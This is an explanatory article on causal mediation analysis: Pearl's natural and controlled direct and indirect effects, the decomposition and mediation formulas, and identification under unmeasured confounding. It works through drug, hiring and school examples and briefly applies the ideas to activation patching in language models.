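# Natural direct and indirect effects: Pearl's definitions, alternatives under unmeasured confounding, and their use in tracing language models

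## What does it mean to divide an effect into a direct and an indirect part?

Causal mediation analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how a cause produces its effect. It considers a treatment X, an outcome Y and a mediator M, a variable that X changes and that in turn changes Y. The total effect is the change in Y that follows when X changes. Roughly, the indirect effect is the part caused by the change in M, and the direct effect is the part that would occur even if M had not changed. "Direct" therefore means only "not through M". For example, a drug that works through five separate enzymes has a direct effect relative to any one of them, which includes its effect through the other four.

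Dividing effects into direct and indirect parts goes back to path analysis, which the geneticist Sewall Wright developed in the 1920s. For decades, social scientists did this with linear equations. The most widely used definitions now come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) extended the idea to nonlinear systems. Since about 2020, researchers have also applied these definitions to language models, where the mediator is a number or list of numbers inside the network.

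### Three examples

Pearl's first example is a birth-control pill, which he takes from a 1976 article by Hesslow. Doctors suspect that the pill causes thrombosis, the formation of blood clots. But pregnancy also causes thrombosis, and the pill prevents pregnancy. So the pill (X) may raise the risk of clots (Y) through its chemistry while lowering it through pregnancy (M), and the total effect could come out near zero even if the chemistry is dangerous. Pearl argues that the direct effect is the more useful quantity here. The total effect depends on marital status and whatever else influences women's chances of becoming pregnant, so it will differ from one society to the next, while the direct effect reflects a stable biological relationship. (This does require the pill to act on the blood in the same way in women who would and would not otherwise have become pregnant, which is plausible but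 not automatic.)

The second example is sex discrimination in hiring. X is the applicant's sex, M is the applicant's qualifications and Y is the hiring decision. Sex may well affect qualifications, for instance through unequal schooling, but a discrimination suit against an employer concerns whether sex influenced the decision directly. Pearl takes his criterion from *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation* (1996), in which the judges of the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit wrote that the central question is whether the employer "would have taken the same action" if the employee's race, age or sex had been different "and everything else had remained the same". In the judges' example, an employer keeps black workers who rank in the top quarter of its staff, but keeps any white worker in the top half. A black worker at the 60th percentile loses the job, while a white worker with the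 same ranking stays. This is a direct effect, because changing the worker's race while holding the ranking fixed changes the outcome. The direct effect depends on the ranking chosen, since both workers would stay at the 90th percentile and both would go at the 30th.

The distinction is useful to governments as well as courts. Pearl (2014) points out in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* that making hiring decisions gender-blind and removing inequality in education are both expensive, and that they act on different paths. It would be good to know beforehand which path accounts for more of the disparity.

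In the third example, a drug (X) treats a disease (Y) but gives patients headaches, for which they take aspirin (M). The aspirin may affect the disease by itself, or it may strengthen or weaken the drug. Someone deciding whether the drug benefits the population, given how people actually use aspirin, needs the total effect. Someone deciding whether to encourage aspirin during treatment needs the drug's effect both with and without aspirin.

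### Equations, graphs and counterfactuals

To make this precise, Pearl writes down how each variable gets its value. His running example in 2014 is a school program. X is 1 for a student who takes part and 0 for one who does not, M is the amount of homework the student does, and Y is the exam score. Two structural equations describe the situation:

m = f(x, u)

y = g(x, m, v)

Each equation describes a one-way mechanism in which the quantities on the right determine the quantity on the left. Here u stands for everything other than the program that affects how much homework a student does, and v stands for everything else that affects the score. A causal graph leaves out the functions and draws an arrow from each variable on the right of an equation to the variable on the left, which gives X → M, M → Y and X → Y. The missing arrows are the strong assumptions, because leaving one out means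 that a variable does not appear at all in another variable's equation.

A unit is one student or one patient, with particular values of u and v. For that unit, M(x) is the value the mediator would take if X were x, and Y(x, m) is the outcome if X were x and M were m. Y(x) is the outcome if X were x and the mediator responded as it normally does, so Y(x) = Y(x, M(x)). These quantities are counterfactuals, and we can compute them by changing the input, keeping u and v fixed, and solving the equations again.

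Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only if treated, so M(0) = 0 and M(1) = 1. The drug works only with aspirin. If 1 stands for recovery, then Y(1, 1) = 1 and Y is 0 for every other combination of treatment and aspirin. The total effect for this patient is Y(1) − Y(0) = 1.

Nobody can observe both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same patient, who either took the drug or did not. Researchers therefore work with averages over many units. The total effect in a population is the mean of Y(x) − Y(x*), where x* is the reference value of the treatment X. Researchers can estimate this mean by assigning X at random.

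That average describes the result of an intervention. Pearl writes E[Y | do(X = 1)] for the mean score if someone put every student into the program, whether or not they wanted to join. This can be quite different from E[Y | X = 1], the observed mean score among students who chose to join, because those students may be the ones who would have studied hard anyway.

### The product rule, and where it breaks

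The traditional way of dividing an effect assumes that both equations are linear:

m = αx + u

y = βx + γm + v

Some invented numbers will help. Say the program adds two hours of homework a week (α = 2), each hour is worth three points on the exam (γ = 3), and the teaching in the program is worth another five points regardless of homework (β = 5). Putting the equation for m into the equation for y gives

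y = (β + αγ)x + γu + v

so joining the program raises the score by 5 + 2 × 3 = 11 points. Five of these are direct and six are indirect. The indirect effect is a product because the change happens in two steps: the program adds two hours, and each of those hours adds three points.

Subtracting 5 from 11 also gives the six. According to VanderWeele (2016), in *Mediation Analysis*, biomedical researchers have tended to subtract and social scientists to multiply, and with ordinary linear regression the two methods give the same number. This agreement doesn't show that the analysis is sound. Pearl (2011) notes in *The Mediation Formula* that the equality is an algebraic fact about the regression coefficients of any three variables, and it holds even if the arrows in the graph point the wrong way.

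Now suppose the program also teaches students how to study, so that an hour of homework is worth four points inside it and still three outside. The equation for the outcome needs an extra term, δxm, with δ = 1:

y = βx + γm + δxm + v

The treatment and the mediator interact, meaning that the effect of each depends on the value of the other. If students average one hour a week outside the program and three inside it, and v averages zero, the mean scores are as follows.

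| | 1 hour of homework | 3 hours of homework |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the program | 3 | 9 |
| In the program | 9 | 17 |

The total effect is 17 − 3 = 14 points, but the size of the indirect effect depends on which students we consider. Two more hours of homework add 6 points for students outside the program and 8 for students in it. The direct effect is ambiguous in the same way, since the program adds 6 points with homework at one hour and 8 with homework at three. The two smaller values add up to 12 and the two larger ones to 16, so neither pair gives the total of 14. Pearl derives the general result for this model. When X goes up by one unit and one measures each path from the starting point, the total exceeds the sum of the two parts by αδ, which here is 2 × 1 = 2 points. Students gain those two points only if they have both the extra hours and the better study habits.

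In the extreme case of the aspirin patient, neither the drug nor aspirin does anything alone, but together they cure the disease. Measured from the untreated state, the direct and indirect effects are both zero, while the total effect is a full recovery. Multiplying or subtracting coefficients cannot divide that recovery into a direct and an indirect share.

An experimenter can isolate a direct effect by holding M fixed, which shuts off the indirect path. The indirect effect can't be isolated this way, because no variable sits on the arrow from X to Y that could be held fixed to shut off the direct path. For this reason, Pearl's 2000 book treated the indirect effect as "void of operational meaning". A year later, he solved the problem by keeping the treatment at its reference value and giving each unit the mediator value it would have had under the new treatment.

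### Confounding, and its three places

So far the coefficients have come for free. Anyone who wants to estimate them from data has to deal with confounding, which arises when two variables have a common cause and so move together for reasons that have nothing to do with one affecting the other. With three variables there are three places where it can occur, and Pearl's school example has a plausible culprit for each:

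- Treatment and mediator: students from well-off families are more likely to seek out the program, and more likely to have somewhere to do homework.
- Mediator and outcome: reading skill affects both the amount of homework and the exam score.
- Treatment and outcome: intelligence draws students to the program and also raises their scores.

If researchers have measured the common cause, they can compare students who are alike in that respect. If they haven't, they can sometimes randomize who enters the program. A coin flip shares no causes with homework or exam scores, so it removes the confounding between treatment and mediator and between treatment and outcome. The confounding between mediator and outcome remains, because the researchers didn't randomize homework.

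The usual procedure is to put M into a regression and treat what is left of the effect of X as the effect with M held fixed. But the regression only compares students who happen to have the same M. Suppose they all did three hours of homework. That is an ordinary amount in the program, but the average outside it is one hour, so the students outside who did three are unusually keen. The regression therefore compares ordinary students in the program with keen students outside it. Keen students may do well on exams for other reasons, and if they do, the estimated direct effect of the program is too small.

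VanderWeele describes how this error reversed the sign of an effect in a randomized trial of cognitive behavioral therapy by Strong and colleagues. After three months, the patients who got the therapy had fewer symptoms of depression, but they were also taking more antidepressants. Perhaps the therapy helped only by getting people to take their medication, in which case a cheaper program aimed at medication alone would work just as well. In the standard regression, antidepressants absurdly appear to make depression worse, and the direct effect of the therapy is larger than its total effect. VanderWeele's explanation is that the people on antidepressants were probably those in harder circumstances, such as a bereavement or a failing relationship. The trial had randomized the therapy but not the use of antidepressants.

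### Activations as mediators

A large language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The standard design is the transformer, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in *Speech and Language Processing*. The model turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, which is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running total that the model updates from layer to layer. In each layer, several attention heads in parallel bring in information from the streams of earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each stream separately. Both add their results to the stream, as *Failure by Interference* (2025) describes. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's stream into a score for each entry in its vocabulary and rescales the scores into probabilities. The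 numbers it computes along the way are its activations, such as the value of one neuron, the output of one head, or the whole stream at a given layer.

A language model parallels the school program fairly closely, with the input text as X, an activation as M, and the probability of a particular next token as Y. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) propose treating the network's computation as the causal graph, with each component as a possible mediator between input and output. There is usually a direct path too, because an attention head only adds to the residual stream, and information about the input can also reach the output without going through that head.

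Researchers who study language models want to separate these effects for much the same reason as in the employment case. Suppose a model refuses a user's request. It may have refused because it represented the request as toxic, or because the request mentioned a demographic group that often comes up in toxic text. The refusal looks the same either way, but Mueller and colleagues expect the first kind of model to behave far more reliably on new requests. Finding an activation that correlates with toxicity doesn't show that the refusal depended on it, since a network can contain information it doesn't use. To test that, researchers change the activation and see what happens to the output, usually by activation patching, which copies in a value from another run.

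They still have to choose which part of the computation to treat as M, because the whole is much too large to interpret. M can be a neuron, an attention head, a layer, or a direction in activation space that matches no single neuron. As with the drug and its five enzymes, what counts as the direct effect depends on this choice.

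## How did Pearl define natural direct and indirect effects?

Choosing a mediator M determines which path counts as indirect, but not how to measure the effect along that path. Holding M fixed isolates only the direct effect.

Subtracting a direct effect from the total effect avoids this problem, but the result depends on the value at which M is held. In the version of the school program where an hour of homework is worth more to students in the program, the direct effect is five points plus one point for each hour of homework, and the total effect is 14 points. If everyone did nine hours, the direct effect would also be 14 points, leaving an indirect effect of zero. At ten hours, the indirect effect would be negative, even though the extra homework raises scores.

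The solution that Pearl found in 2001 avoids choosing one value of M for everyone.

### Controlled and natural effects

"Hold M fixed" can mean that someone picks a value m and imposes it on the whole population. Pearl calls this the prescriptive reading, and it gives the controlled direct effect:

CDE(m) = mean of Y(x, m) − Y(x*, m)

On what Pearl calls the descriptive reading, each unit keeps the value of M it would have under the reference treatment. This gives the natural direct effect.

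The two readings give different answers for a patient who takes aspirin only if treated, and whom the drug helps only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because this patient takes no aspirin without treatment. The controlled direct effect is also zero if we rule out aspirin, but it is a full recovery if we require it. A doctor who can prescribe the drug and aspirin together will care about the controlled effect, and can use it without knowing the patient's habits, which the natural effect depends on.

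Pearl motivates the natural direct effect with a manufacturer that is thinking of removing a drug's side effect, headache, and wonders whether the drug would still work as well. Patients take aspirin for their headaches, so the new product would leave each patient with the headaches and the aspirin that they would have had without treatment. The natural direct effect is the effect of the drug under these conditions. Controlled effects can't be used to answer the manufacturer's question, because each one describes a population in which everybody takes the same amount of aspirin. Real patients take different amounts for reasons unrelated to the drug, and those reasons may also affect how well the drug works for them. Setting everyone's headaches to zero wouldn't match the new product either, since people get headaches without the drug too.

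In 2011 Pearl added the case of employers who prefer men for well-paid jobs and women for badly paid ones. The controlled effect of sex then has opposite signs at the two levels of pay, so looking at one level, or averaging over both, misses the pattern. This is a good argument against relying on a single controlled effect, but a weaker one for the natural effect, because the natural effect for a population is also an average in which opposite effects can cancel.

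### The definitions

For one unit, the natural direct effect of changing X from x* to x is

Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x*)

The first term has one counterfactual inside another. To compute it, we set X to x* and solve the equation for M. Then we set X to x, hold M at that value, and solve for Y. Any change in Y must have come along the direct path, because M still has the value it had under x*.

The natural indirect effect is

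Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x*)

The natural indirect effect, which has no controlled version, keeps x* in the equation for Y but changes M to the value it would have had under x. In the aspirin example, we withhold the drug from a patient but give them as much aspirin as they would have taken if they had been on the drug. If the patient improves, the drug's direct action can't be responsible.

The natural effects for a population are the means of these differences. Each unit's own value of M enters its Y before averaging, which generally gives a different result from assigning every unit the average M.

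In the hiring example, let x* stand for a man and x for a woman. The natural direct effect is the change in men's hiring rate if employers treated their applications as though women had sent them. The natural indirect effect is the change if men had the qualifications they would have had as women, while employers went on treating them as men. Pearl also describes a firm considering whether to hide a decision from a competitor. To predict the result of hiding it, the firm needs to know the decision's natural direct effect, which leaves out the competitor's reaction. The firm could instead bluff by making the competitor believe in the decision while secretly ordering its own staff to ignore it. To predict the result of the bluff, it needs to know the natural indirect effect.

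The epidemiologists Robins and Greenland had already proposed the same direct effect, under the name "pure", in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (1992). Pearl adopted their definition and changed the name, as Robins and Richardson point out in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (2010). Robins and Greenland also showed that randomizing the treatment does not separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions, even in a crossover trial, where each patient spends one period on the treatment and another off it. If treatment and mediator interact, randomizing both is still not enough. According to Pearl, researchers then neglected natural effects for nine years because they thought the idea had no empirical content. His 2001 paper revived interest by giving conditions under which both effects can be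 estimated from data.

### Why the parts may not add up

We can get from Y(x*) to Y(x) in two ways. If we change the mediator first and then the treatment, we pass through Y(x*, M(x)). If we change the treatment first, we pass through Y(x, M(x*)).

Suppose we change the mediator first. That step is the natural indirect effect. What remains is the step from Y(x*, M(x)) to Y(x), in which the treatment changes while M stays at M(x). Taken in the opposite direction, from x back to x*, this step is a natural direct effect with x as the reference value. So the total effect (TE) equals the natural indirect effect (NIE) minus the natural direct effect (NDE) of the reverse change:

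TE(x* → x) = NIE(x* → x) − NDE(x → x*)

This is Pearl's decomposition theorem. Changing the treatment first gives its twin:

TE(x* → x) = NDE(x* → x) − NIE(x → x*)

Despite the minus signs, the total effect in a linear model is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. Every effect in such a model is proportional to x − x*, so reversing the change reverses the effect's sign without changing its size. Subtracting the direct effect of leaving the program is therefore the same as adding the direct effect of joining it.

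With an interaction, the direct effect of leaving the school program is not just the direct effect of joining with its sign reversed, which is why the direct and indirect effects of joining added up to less than the total effect. A student who does one hour of homework gains 6 points by joining, but a student who does three hours loses 8 points by leaving. The natural indirect effect of joining is also 6 points, and subtracting the direct effect of leaving from it gives the correct total, 6 − (−8) = 14.

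A curved relationship alone doesn't cause this. If the treatment adds the same amount to Y at every value of M, the direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect, however irregularly M responds to X. But an interaction can appear even in a model with no explicit interaction term. In one of Pearl's 2011 examples, the treatment adds 0.5 to a hidden score directly and 0.25 through the mediator. A person responds if the score plus random noise passes a threshold. The contributions to the score are additive, and a standard regression analysis would put the share of the effect explained by the mediator at one third.

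But the chance of passing the threshold is not a linear function of the score. In the logistic version of the model, with the threshold two units above the average untreated score, the natural indirect effect is 28 percent of the total effect, but shutting off the path through M would remove 39 percent of it. This is because many of the people who respond need both the direct and the mediated increase in their score to pass the threshold. With the threshold two units below the average untreated score, the figures are 40 and 27 percent, because for many people either increase alone would have been enough. So whether treatment and mediator interact depends partly on whether we measure the score or the response.

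### The drug and the enzyme

Pearl's main numerical example concerns a drug (X) that helps patients recover (Y) and stimulates an enzyme (M). The enzyme is present in 75 percent of treated patients and 40 percent of untreated patients. The recovery rates are as follows.

| | No enzyme | Enzyme |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Treated | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The controlled direct effect of the drug is therefore 0.20 for patients without the enzyme and 0.50 for patients with it. The enzyme seems to have little effect by itself but a large effect when the drug is present.

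Calculating the natural effects requires the recovery rate in four situations, two of which never occur. A treated population recovers at a rate of 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.70, and an untreated one at 0.40 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.24. (Pearl's printed calculation has 0.10 instead of 0.60, but his total is right.) If patients took the drug but their enzyme stayed as it would have been without the drug, the rate would be 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.56. If they didn't take the drug but their enzyme was as it would have been with the drug, the rate would be 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.275.

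| | Enzyme as if untreated | Enzyme as if treated |
|---|---|---|
| Without the drug | 0.24 | 0.275 |
| With the drug | 0.56 | 0.70 |

Combining one group's recovery rates with the other group's enzyme levels in this way is valid only under certain conditions. Pearl assumes a randomized trial in which nothing confounds the relationship between the enzyme and recovery. Each effect is then a difference between entries in the table.

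| Effect | Calculation | Result | What it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.70 − 0.24 | 0.46 | How much does the drug raise the recovery rate? |
| Natural direct | 0.56 − 0.24 | 0.32 | How much would a version that left the enzyme alone raise it? |
| Natural indirect | 0.275 − 0.24 | 0.035 | How much would a drug that only stimulated the enzyme raise it? |
| Total indirect | 0.70 − 0.56 | 0.14 | How much benefit would disappear if the drug stopped stimulating the enzyme? |
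| Mediated interaction | 0.14 − 0.035 | 0.105 | How much of the benefit needs both the drug's own action and the extra enzyme? |

The natural direct effect is also the average of the two controlled effects, weighted by how common the enzyme is without treatment: 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.32. The natural indirect effect is the drug's effect on the enzyme, 0.35, multiplied by the enzyme's effect in untreated patients, 0.10, rather than an average of the controlled effects. So the old product rule still holds for a mediator with only two values, provided that we measure the second factor at the reference treatment.

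The two indirect effects have very different practical implications. A company that sold a cheap enzyme stimulant instead of the drug would keep less than 8 percent of the benefit (0.035 out of 0.46), while one that removed the stimulation from the drug would lose 30 percent (0.14 out of 0.46). In Pearl's terms, 0.035 measures how far mediation is sufficient for the effect, and 0.14 measures how far it is necessary. He concludes that the enzyme acts more like a catalyst for the drug than like a treatment.

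In 2011 Pearl made a stronger claim about the second figure, writing that 30.4 percent of those who recovered owed their recovery to the stimulation of the enzyme. That doesn't follow, because the 30.4 percent is a share of the 46-point increase, while 70 percent of treated patients recover, including many who would have recovered anyway. The figure is also a net one, so if the enzyme harms some patients, it must be decisive for more people than the difference suggests. In his 2014 version, which replaces the drug with a training program and the enzyme with homework, Pearl correctly describes the figure as a share of the increase.

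### Two quantities with one name

In the table, the natural indirect effect is 0.035, following Pearl's definition. VanderWeele and many epidemiologists use the same name for 0.14. For example, *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke*, which examines whether smoking leads to strokes by widening small veins, defines the natural indirect effect as the pure indirect effect plus the mediated interaction. In the enzyme example, those are 0.035 and 0.105, which add up to 0.14. Two studies of the same data could therefore report "natural indirect effects" that differ by a factor of four without either being wrong.

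Some authors avoid the problem with longer names. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* distinguishes a "pure natural indirect effect" from a "total natural indirect effect", and does the same for direct effects. Peña (2023), in *Alternative Measures of Direct and Indirect Effects*, follows Pearl and treats "natural" and "pure" as synonyms. The simplest settlement is to leave the name "natural indirect effect" with Pearl's quantity, which had it first, and to call the other one the total indirect effect:

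total indirect effect = mean of Y(x) − Y(x, M(x*))

Pearl's more substantial complaint is about defining the indirect effect as the total effect minus the natural direct effect. The two parts then always add up to the total, but only by definition. He calls such an indirect effect redundant and objects that it doesn't describe the same change, from x* to x, as the other effects do.

Calling the total indirect effect redundant seems too harsh. It has its own counterfactual formula, and Pearl himself uses it to measure how much of the outcome we could prevent by blocking the path through M. His point about direction is sound, and the enzyme example illustrates it.

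Suppose we take treatment as the reference value and ask what happens when we withdraw the drug. The natural indirect effect is now the change in recovery if patients keep taking the drug but their enzyme falls to the untreated level, which is 0.56 − 0.70 = −0.14. That is the old total indirect effect with its sign reversed. The new total indirect effect is 0.24 − 0.275 = −0.035, the old natural indirect effect with its sign reversed. The same holds in general:

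NIE(x → x*) = mean of Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x) = −(total indirect effect of x* → x)

The natural and total indirect effects measure the same path, but they hold the direct influence of the treatment at different values. For a drug, the obvious reference value is no drug, but an applicant's sex has no obvious reference value, and the choice affects the result. Suppose employers become blind to sex while qualifications stay as they are. They could treat everyone as they used to treat men, or everyone as they used to treat women. With men as the reference, the gap that remains is the natural indirect effect in the first case and the total indirect effect in the second.

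VanderWeele's three-way decomposition of 2013 avoids having to assign the overlap to either path. It divides the total effect into the natural direct effect, Pearl's natural indirect effect and the mediated interaction, here 0.32 + 0.035 + 0.105 = 0.46. In *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, the formula for the mediated interaction in one individual is, in the present notation,

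Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x*)) + Y(x*, M(x*))

The mediated interaction compares the treatment's effect at the new value of the mediator with its effect at the old one. In the enzyme example, it is the change in how common the enzyme is, 0.35, multiplied by the difference between the two controlled effects, 0.30, which gives 0.105. Unlike the indirect effects, it stays the same when we swap the reference value.

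The mediated interaction can be positive or negative. For the aspirin patient, who needs the drug and aspirin together, both natural effects are 0 and the mediated interaction is 1. Suppose another patient also takes aspirin only if treated, but either the drug or aspirin alone would cure them. The natural direct and indirect effects are then both 1, but the total effect is also 1, so the mediated interaction is −1. The total indirect effect is 0, because removing the aspirin from a patient who has the drug changes nothing. Someone who reported only the total indirect effect would conclude that aspirin has no part in this patient's recovery, even though aspirin alone would have cured them.

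A year later, VanderWeele split the natural direct effect in two, using a fixed level of the mediator as a baseline. If the baseline is "no enzyme", the 0.32 consists of the controlled direct effect of 0.20 and a "reference interaction" of 0.12, which is the additional benefit to the 40 percent of patients who would have the enzyme without the drug. If the baseline is "enzyme present", these become 0.50 and −0.18. This four-way version shows more of the structure but requires a second arbitrary reference value.

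### Switching paths off

With more than one mediator, we may want the effect along a single path. Suppose that a drug causes headaches (M₁), that patients take aspirin (M₂) for their headaches, and that doctors also recommend some aspirin with the drug. Aspirin helps recovery, and headaches slow it down. To keep things simple, say the drug has no other effect on recovery. The equations then have the same form as in an example of Pearl's:

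m₁ = f₁(x, u₁)

m₂ = f₂(x, m₁, u₂)

y = g(m₁, m₂, v)

To measure how much the drug helps by causing headaches that people treat with aspirin, we can't hold headaches or aspirin constant, because both must change for this path to work. Pearl instead changes the inputs to each variable's equation. An input takes its new value if its arrow is on the chosen path, and otherwise takes the value it would have had under x*. The path-specific effect is the total effect of X in this altered model.

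Suppose the drug causes one headache. Patients take one aspirin per headache, plus two on the doctor's advice if they are on the drug. Each aspirin adds three points to a recovery score, and each headache subtracts one. A treated patient has one headache, takes three aspirins and scores 9 − 1 = 8, while an untreated patient scores zero. To find the effect along the path from drug to headache to aspirin to recovery, we calculate aspirin use with the new headache but without the doctor's advice, which gives one aspirin. We then calculate recovery with that one aspirin and the old number of headaches, zero, which gives an effect of 3 points. The same method gives 6 points for the path through the doctor's advice and −1 for the path from headache directly to recovery. The three effects add up to the total effect of 8 because the equations are linear.

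The natural effects are the simplest cases of this method. For the natural direct effect, the equation for Y receives x and the equation for M receives x*. For the natural indirect effect, the equation for Y receives x* and the equation for M receives x. When a path is switched off, its arrow still carries what it carried at the reference value, rather than being removed or set to zero, so the choice of reference still matters. Pearl notes that the effect along the headache-and-aspirin path cannot be estimated from ordinary data, even if there is no hidden confounding.

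Pearl argued that if policies can work by changing which signals a mechanism receives, then selecting inputs is more basic to causation than setting variables. In 2011 he rejected the statisticians' slogan "no causation without manipulation". Robins and Richardson reply that the slogan can be kept. They agree that, without further assumptions, no experiment on X, M and Y alone corresponds to the natural direct effect. But they show that the scenario Pearl used to defend this effect implicitly adds variables to the graph, and that in the larger graph the natural direct effect is the result of an ordinary intervention.

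One could, for instance, split the enzyme drug into an ingredient that stimulates the enzyme and another that acts on the disease, and then give patients only the second. In the hiring case, the applicant's sex reaches the employer as information on a form, and one can change the form without changing the applicant's schooling. Pearl makes nearly the same observation when he says that the employer's perception of the applicant's gender is really what causes the hiring decision. Such a split is more convincing for some treatments than for others. Robins and Richardson recommend trying to spell it out, partly because the attempt can show that the intervention is "quite a stretch".

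## What must be assumed to estimate natural effects, and what does a hidden common cause do?

In the enzyme example, the recovery rate of 0.56 was for people who take the drug but keep the enzyme they would have had without it. No patient in the trial was in that position, so estimating that rate takes assumptions as well as data. Statisticians call a causal quantity identified when the observed data and stated assumptions together determine it. Most of the assumptions that identify natural effects are common to any causal study, but one concerns pairs of events that can't both happen.

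### The ordinary conditions

Consistency means that the values we observe in a unit are its counterfactual values under the treatment it received. If a patient took the drug, their enzyme level is M(1) and their recovery is Y(1). Robins and Richardson explain that this requires that a treatment's effect not depend on whether the patient chose it or someone imposed it, or on the treatments other patients receive. The same must hold for the mediator's effect. If homework raises a student's score less when a teacher forces it, then "the score with three hours of homework" has no single value. Grading on a curve would also violate the condition, because each student's score would depend on how much the others studied.

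Positivity means that the data contain the combinations of treatment and mediator that the calculation uses. Suppose every treated patient took aspirin and no untreated patient did. The data would then include no treated patients without aspirin and no untreated patients with it, so we couldn't calculate either natural effect.

There must also be no unmeasured confounding between treatment and outcome, mediator and outcome, or treatment and mediator. Naimi, Kaufman and MacLehose (2014) note in *Mediation misgivings* that a controlled direct effect doesn't require the last of these conditions. Natural effects require it because they depend on how the mediator responds to the treatment.

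Researchers can adjust for different covariates, or measured common causes, to remove the confounding in each place. In the school program, these would be family background, reading skill and intelligence, and Pearl shows that the three may be correlated with one another. But he warns against adjusting for everything at once. If two variables have a common effect, comparing people with the same value of that effect makes the two variables correlated, just as two coin tosses become correlated if we look only at pairs with at least one tail. So in some graphs, adjusting for one covariate removes the confounding between X and M, and adding a second covariate brings it back.

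Finally, the treatment must not affect any common cause of the mediator and the outcome, even a measured one.

### The mediation formula

We can estimate the mean outcomes under x and x* by comparing treated and untreated people. The mean of Y(x, M(x*)) is harder to estimate. It is the mean outcome when treatment is x but the mediator takes the value it would have under x*. If there are covariates, each line of the derivation should hold among people with the same covariate values.

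We begin by sorting people according to the mediator value they would have under x*:

E[Y(x, M(x*))] = Σₘ E[Y(x, m) | M(x*) = m] × P(M(x*) = m)

This is a rule of probability and needs no causal assumption. The next step does:

E[Y(x, m) | M(x*) = m] = E[Y(x, m)]

It assumes cross-world independence, meaning that the outcome under one treatment value is independent of the mediator under another. In the enzyme example, this implies that, at any given enzyme level, patients who would have the enzyme without the drug would do no better or worse on the drug than patients who wouldn't.

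Each of the two remaining quantities involves only one treatment value. For the mediator,

P(M(x*) = m) = P(M(x*) = m | X = x*) = P(M = m | X = x*)

The first equality holds if nothing confounds treatment and mediator, and the second is consistency. For the outcome,

E[Y(x, m)] = E[Y(x, m) | X = x] = E[Y(x, m) | X = x, M = m] = E[Y | X = x, M = m]

Here the first equality requires no confounding between treatment and outcome. The second requires no confounding between mediator and outcome among people with the same treatment, and the third is consistency again. Positivity ensures that there are people in each group to average over. Putting the pieces together gives

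E[Y(x, M(x*))] = Σₘ E[Y | X = x, M = m] × P(M = m | X = x*)

For the enzyme data, this gives the earlier figure of 0.56. Subtracting the mean outcome under x* gives the natural direct effect, and swapping x and x* in the derivation gives the natural indirect effect. Pearl calls the two results the mediation formula:

NDE = Σₘ (E[Y | X = x, M = m] − E[Y | X = x*, M = m]) × P(M = m | X = x*)

NIE = Σₘ E[Y | X = x*, M = m] × (P(M = m | X = x) − P(M = m | X = x*))

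With covariates, we apply the formula within each group of similar people and average the results, weighting each group by its share of the population.

### Why a perfect trial is not enough

Randomizing the treatment justifies the line for the mediator, and randomizing both treatment and mediator justifies the line for the outcome. Pearl stresses that no experiment of this kind justifies the cross-world step, because researchers can't create the independence by design and it has to hold naturally in the population.

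To check it directly, we would need to know M(0) and Y(1, m) for the same patient, which we can't learn by adding more patients. The only way to find out how much aspirin an untreated patient would take on the drug is to give them the drug, and then, as Pearl points out, they no longer belong in the untreated group.

We can calculate how much depends on cross-world independence by dropping it, keeping the other conditions, and finding the range of natural direct effects that remains possible. Robins and Richardson derived this range, and *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) gives the formula. For the enzyme data, the reasoning goes as follows.

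Without the drug, 60 percent of patients would lack the enzyme and 40 percent would have it. On the drug, 40 percent of all patients would recover without the enzyme, and 80 percent would recover with it. At best, everyone who would recover without the enzyme is in the group that would lack it, and everyone in the other group would recover with it. The rate then rises from 0.56 to 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80. At worst, everyone who would recover without the enzyme is in the group that would have it anyway, and so are all of the 20 percent who wouldn't recover even with it. No one in the group that would lack the enzyme then recovers, and the rate falls to 0 + 0.20 = 0.20.

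Subtracting the untreated recovery rate of 0.24 leaves a natural direct effect anywhere from −0.04 to 0.56, compared with the formula's 0.32. The same reasoning puts the natural indirect effect between −0.19 and 0.26. These ranges would remain even in an infinitely large trial. Only an unusual population would produce the extremes, but the trial can't rule them out, so either effect could be positive or negative. *Uncovering Causal Mechanisms* (Chetty and Imai, 2025) makes the general point that if researchers randomize the treatment in one group and both treatment and mediator in another, the range for the indirect effect always includes zero.

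In principle, a different experiment could measure Y(x, M(x*)) directly. Chetty and Imai describe one that records each person's mediator and outcome under treatment x*, then gives the same person treatment x while holding the mediator at its recorded value. This works only if the first round doesn't affect the outcome of the second, so it can't be used when people recover from the disease or die of it in the first round. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions*, give logic gates in a digital circuit as a case where the same unit's responses to both treatments might be available.

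Another option is to replace cross-world independence with the assumption that each person's direct effect is the same at every value of the mediator. The natural direct effect then equals the controlled one, and the relation between M(x*) and Y(x, m) no longer matters. Data can at least refute this assumption, and they do here, because the average controlled effect is 0.20 without the enzyme and 0.50 with it.

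### The dispute over cross-world independence

In defense, Pearl argues that nobody should try to judge such independences by thinking about pairs of counterfactuals. In the structural equations m = f(x, u) and y = g(x, m, v), M(x*) varies between people only because u does, and Y(x, m) varies only because v does. If u and v are independent, then so are M(x*) and Y(x, m), for any treatment values. On this view, a researcher only has to ask whether homework and exam scores have common causes other than the program. Pearl considers the assumption that they have none much like the no-confounding assumptions in all causal research.

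Robins and Richardson object that the same graph also fits a weaker model, which assumes independence only between quantities under the same treatment. The two models predict the same results for every experiment on X, M and Y, but they differ on natural effects. Someone who relied on the stronger model could therefore get the natural direct effect wrong, and no such experiment would reveal the error.

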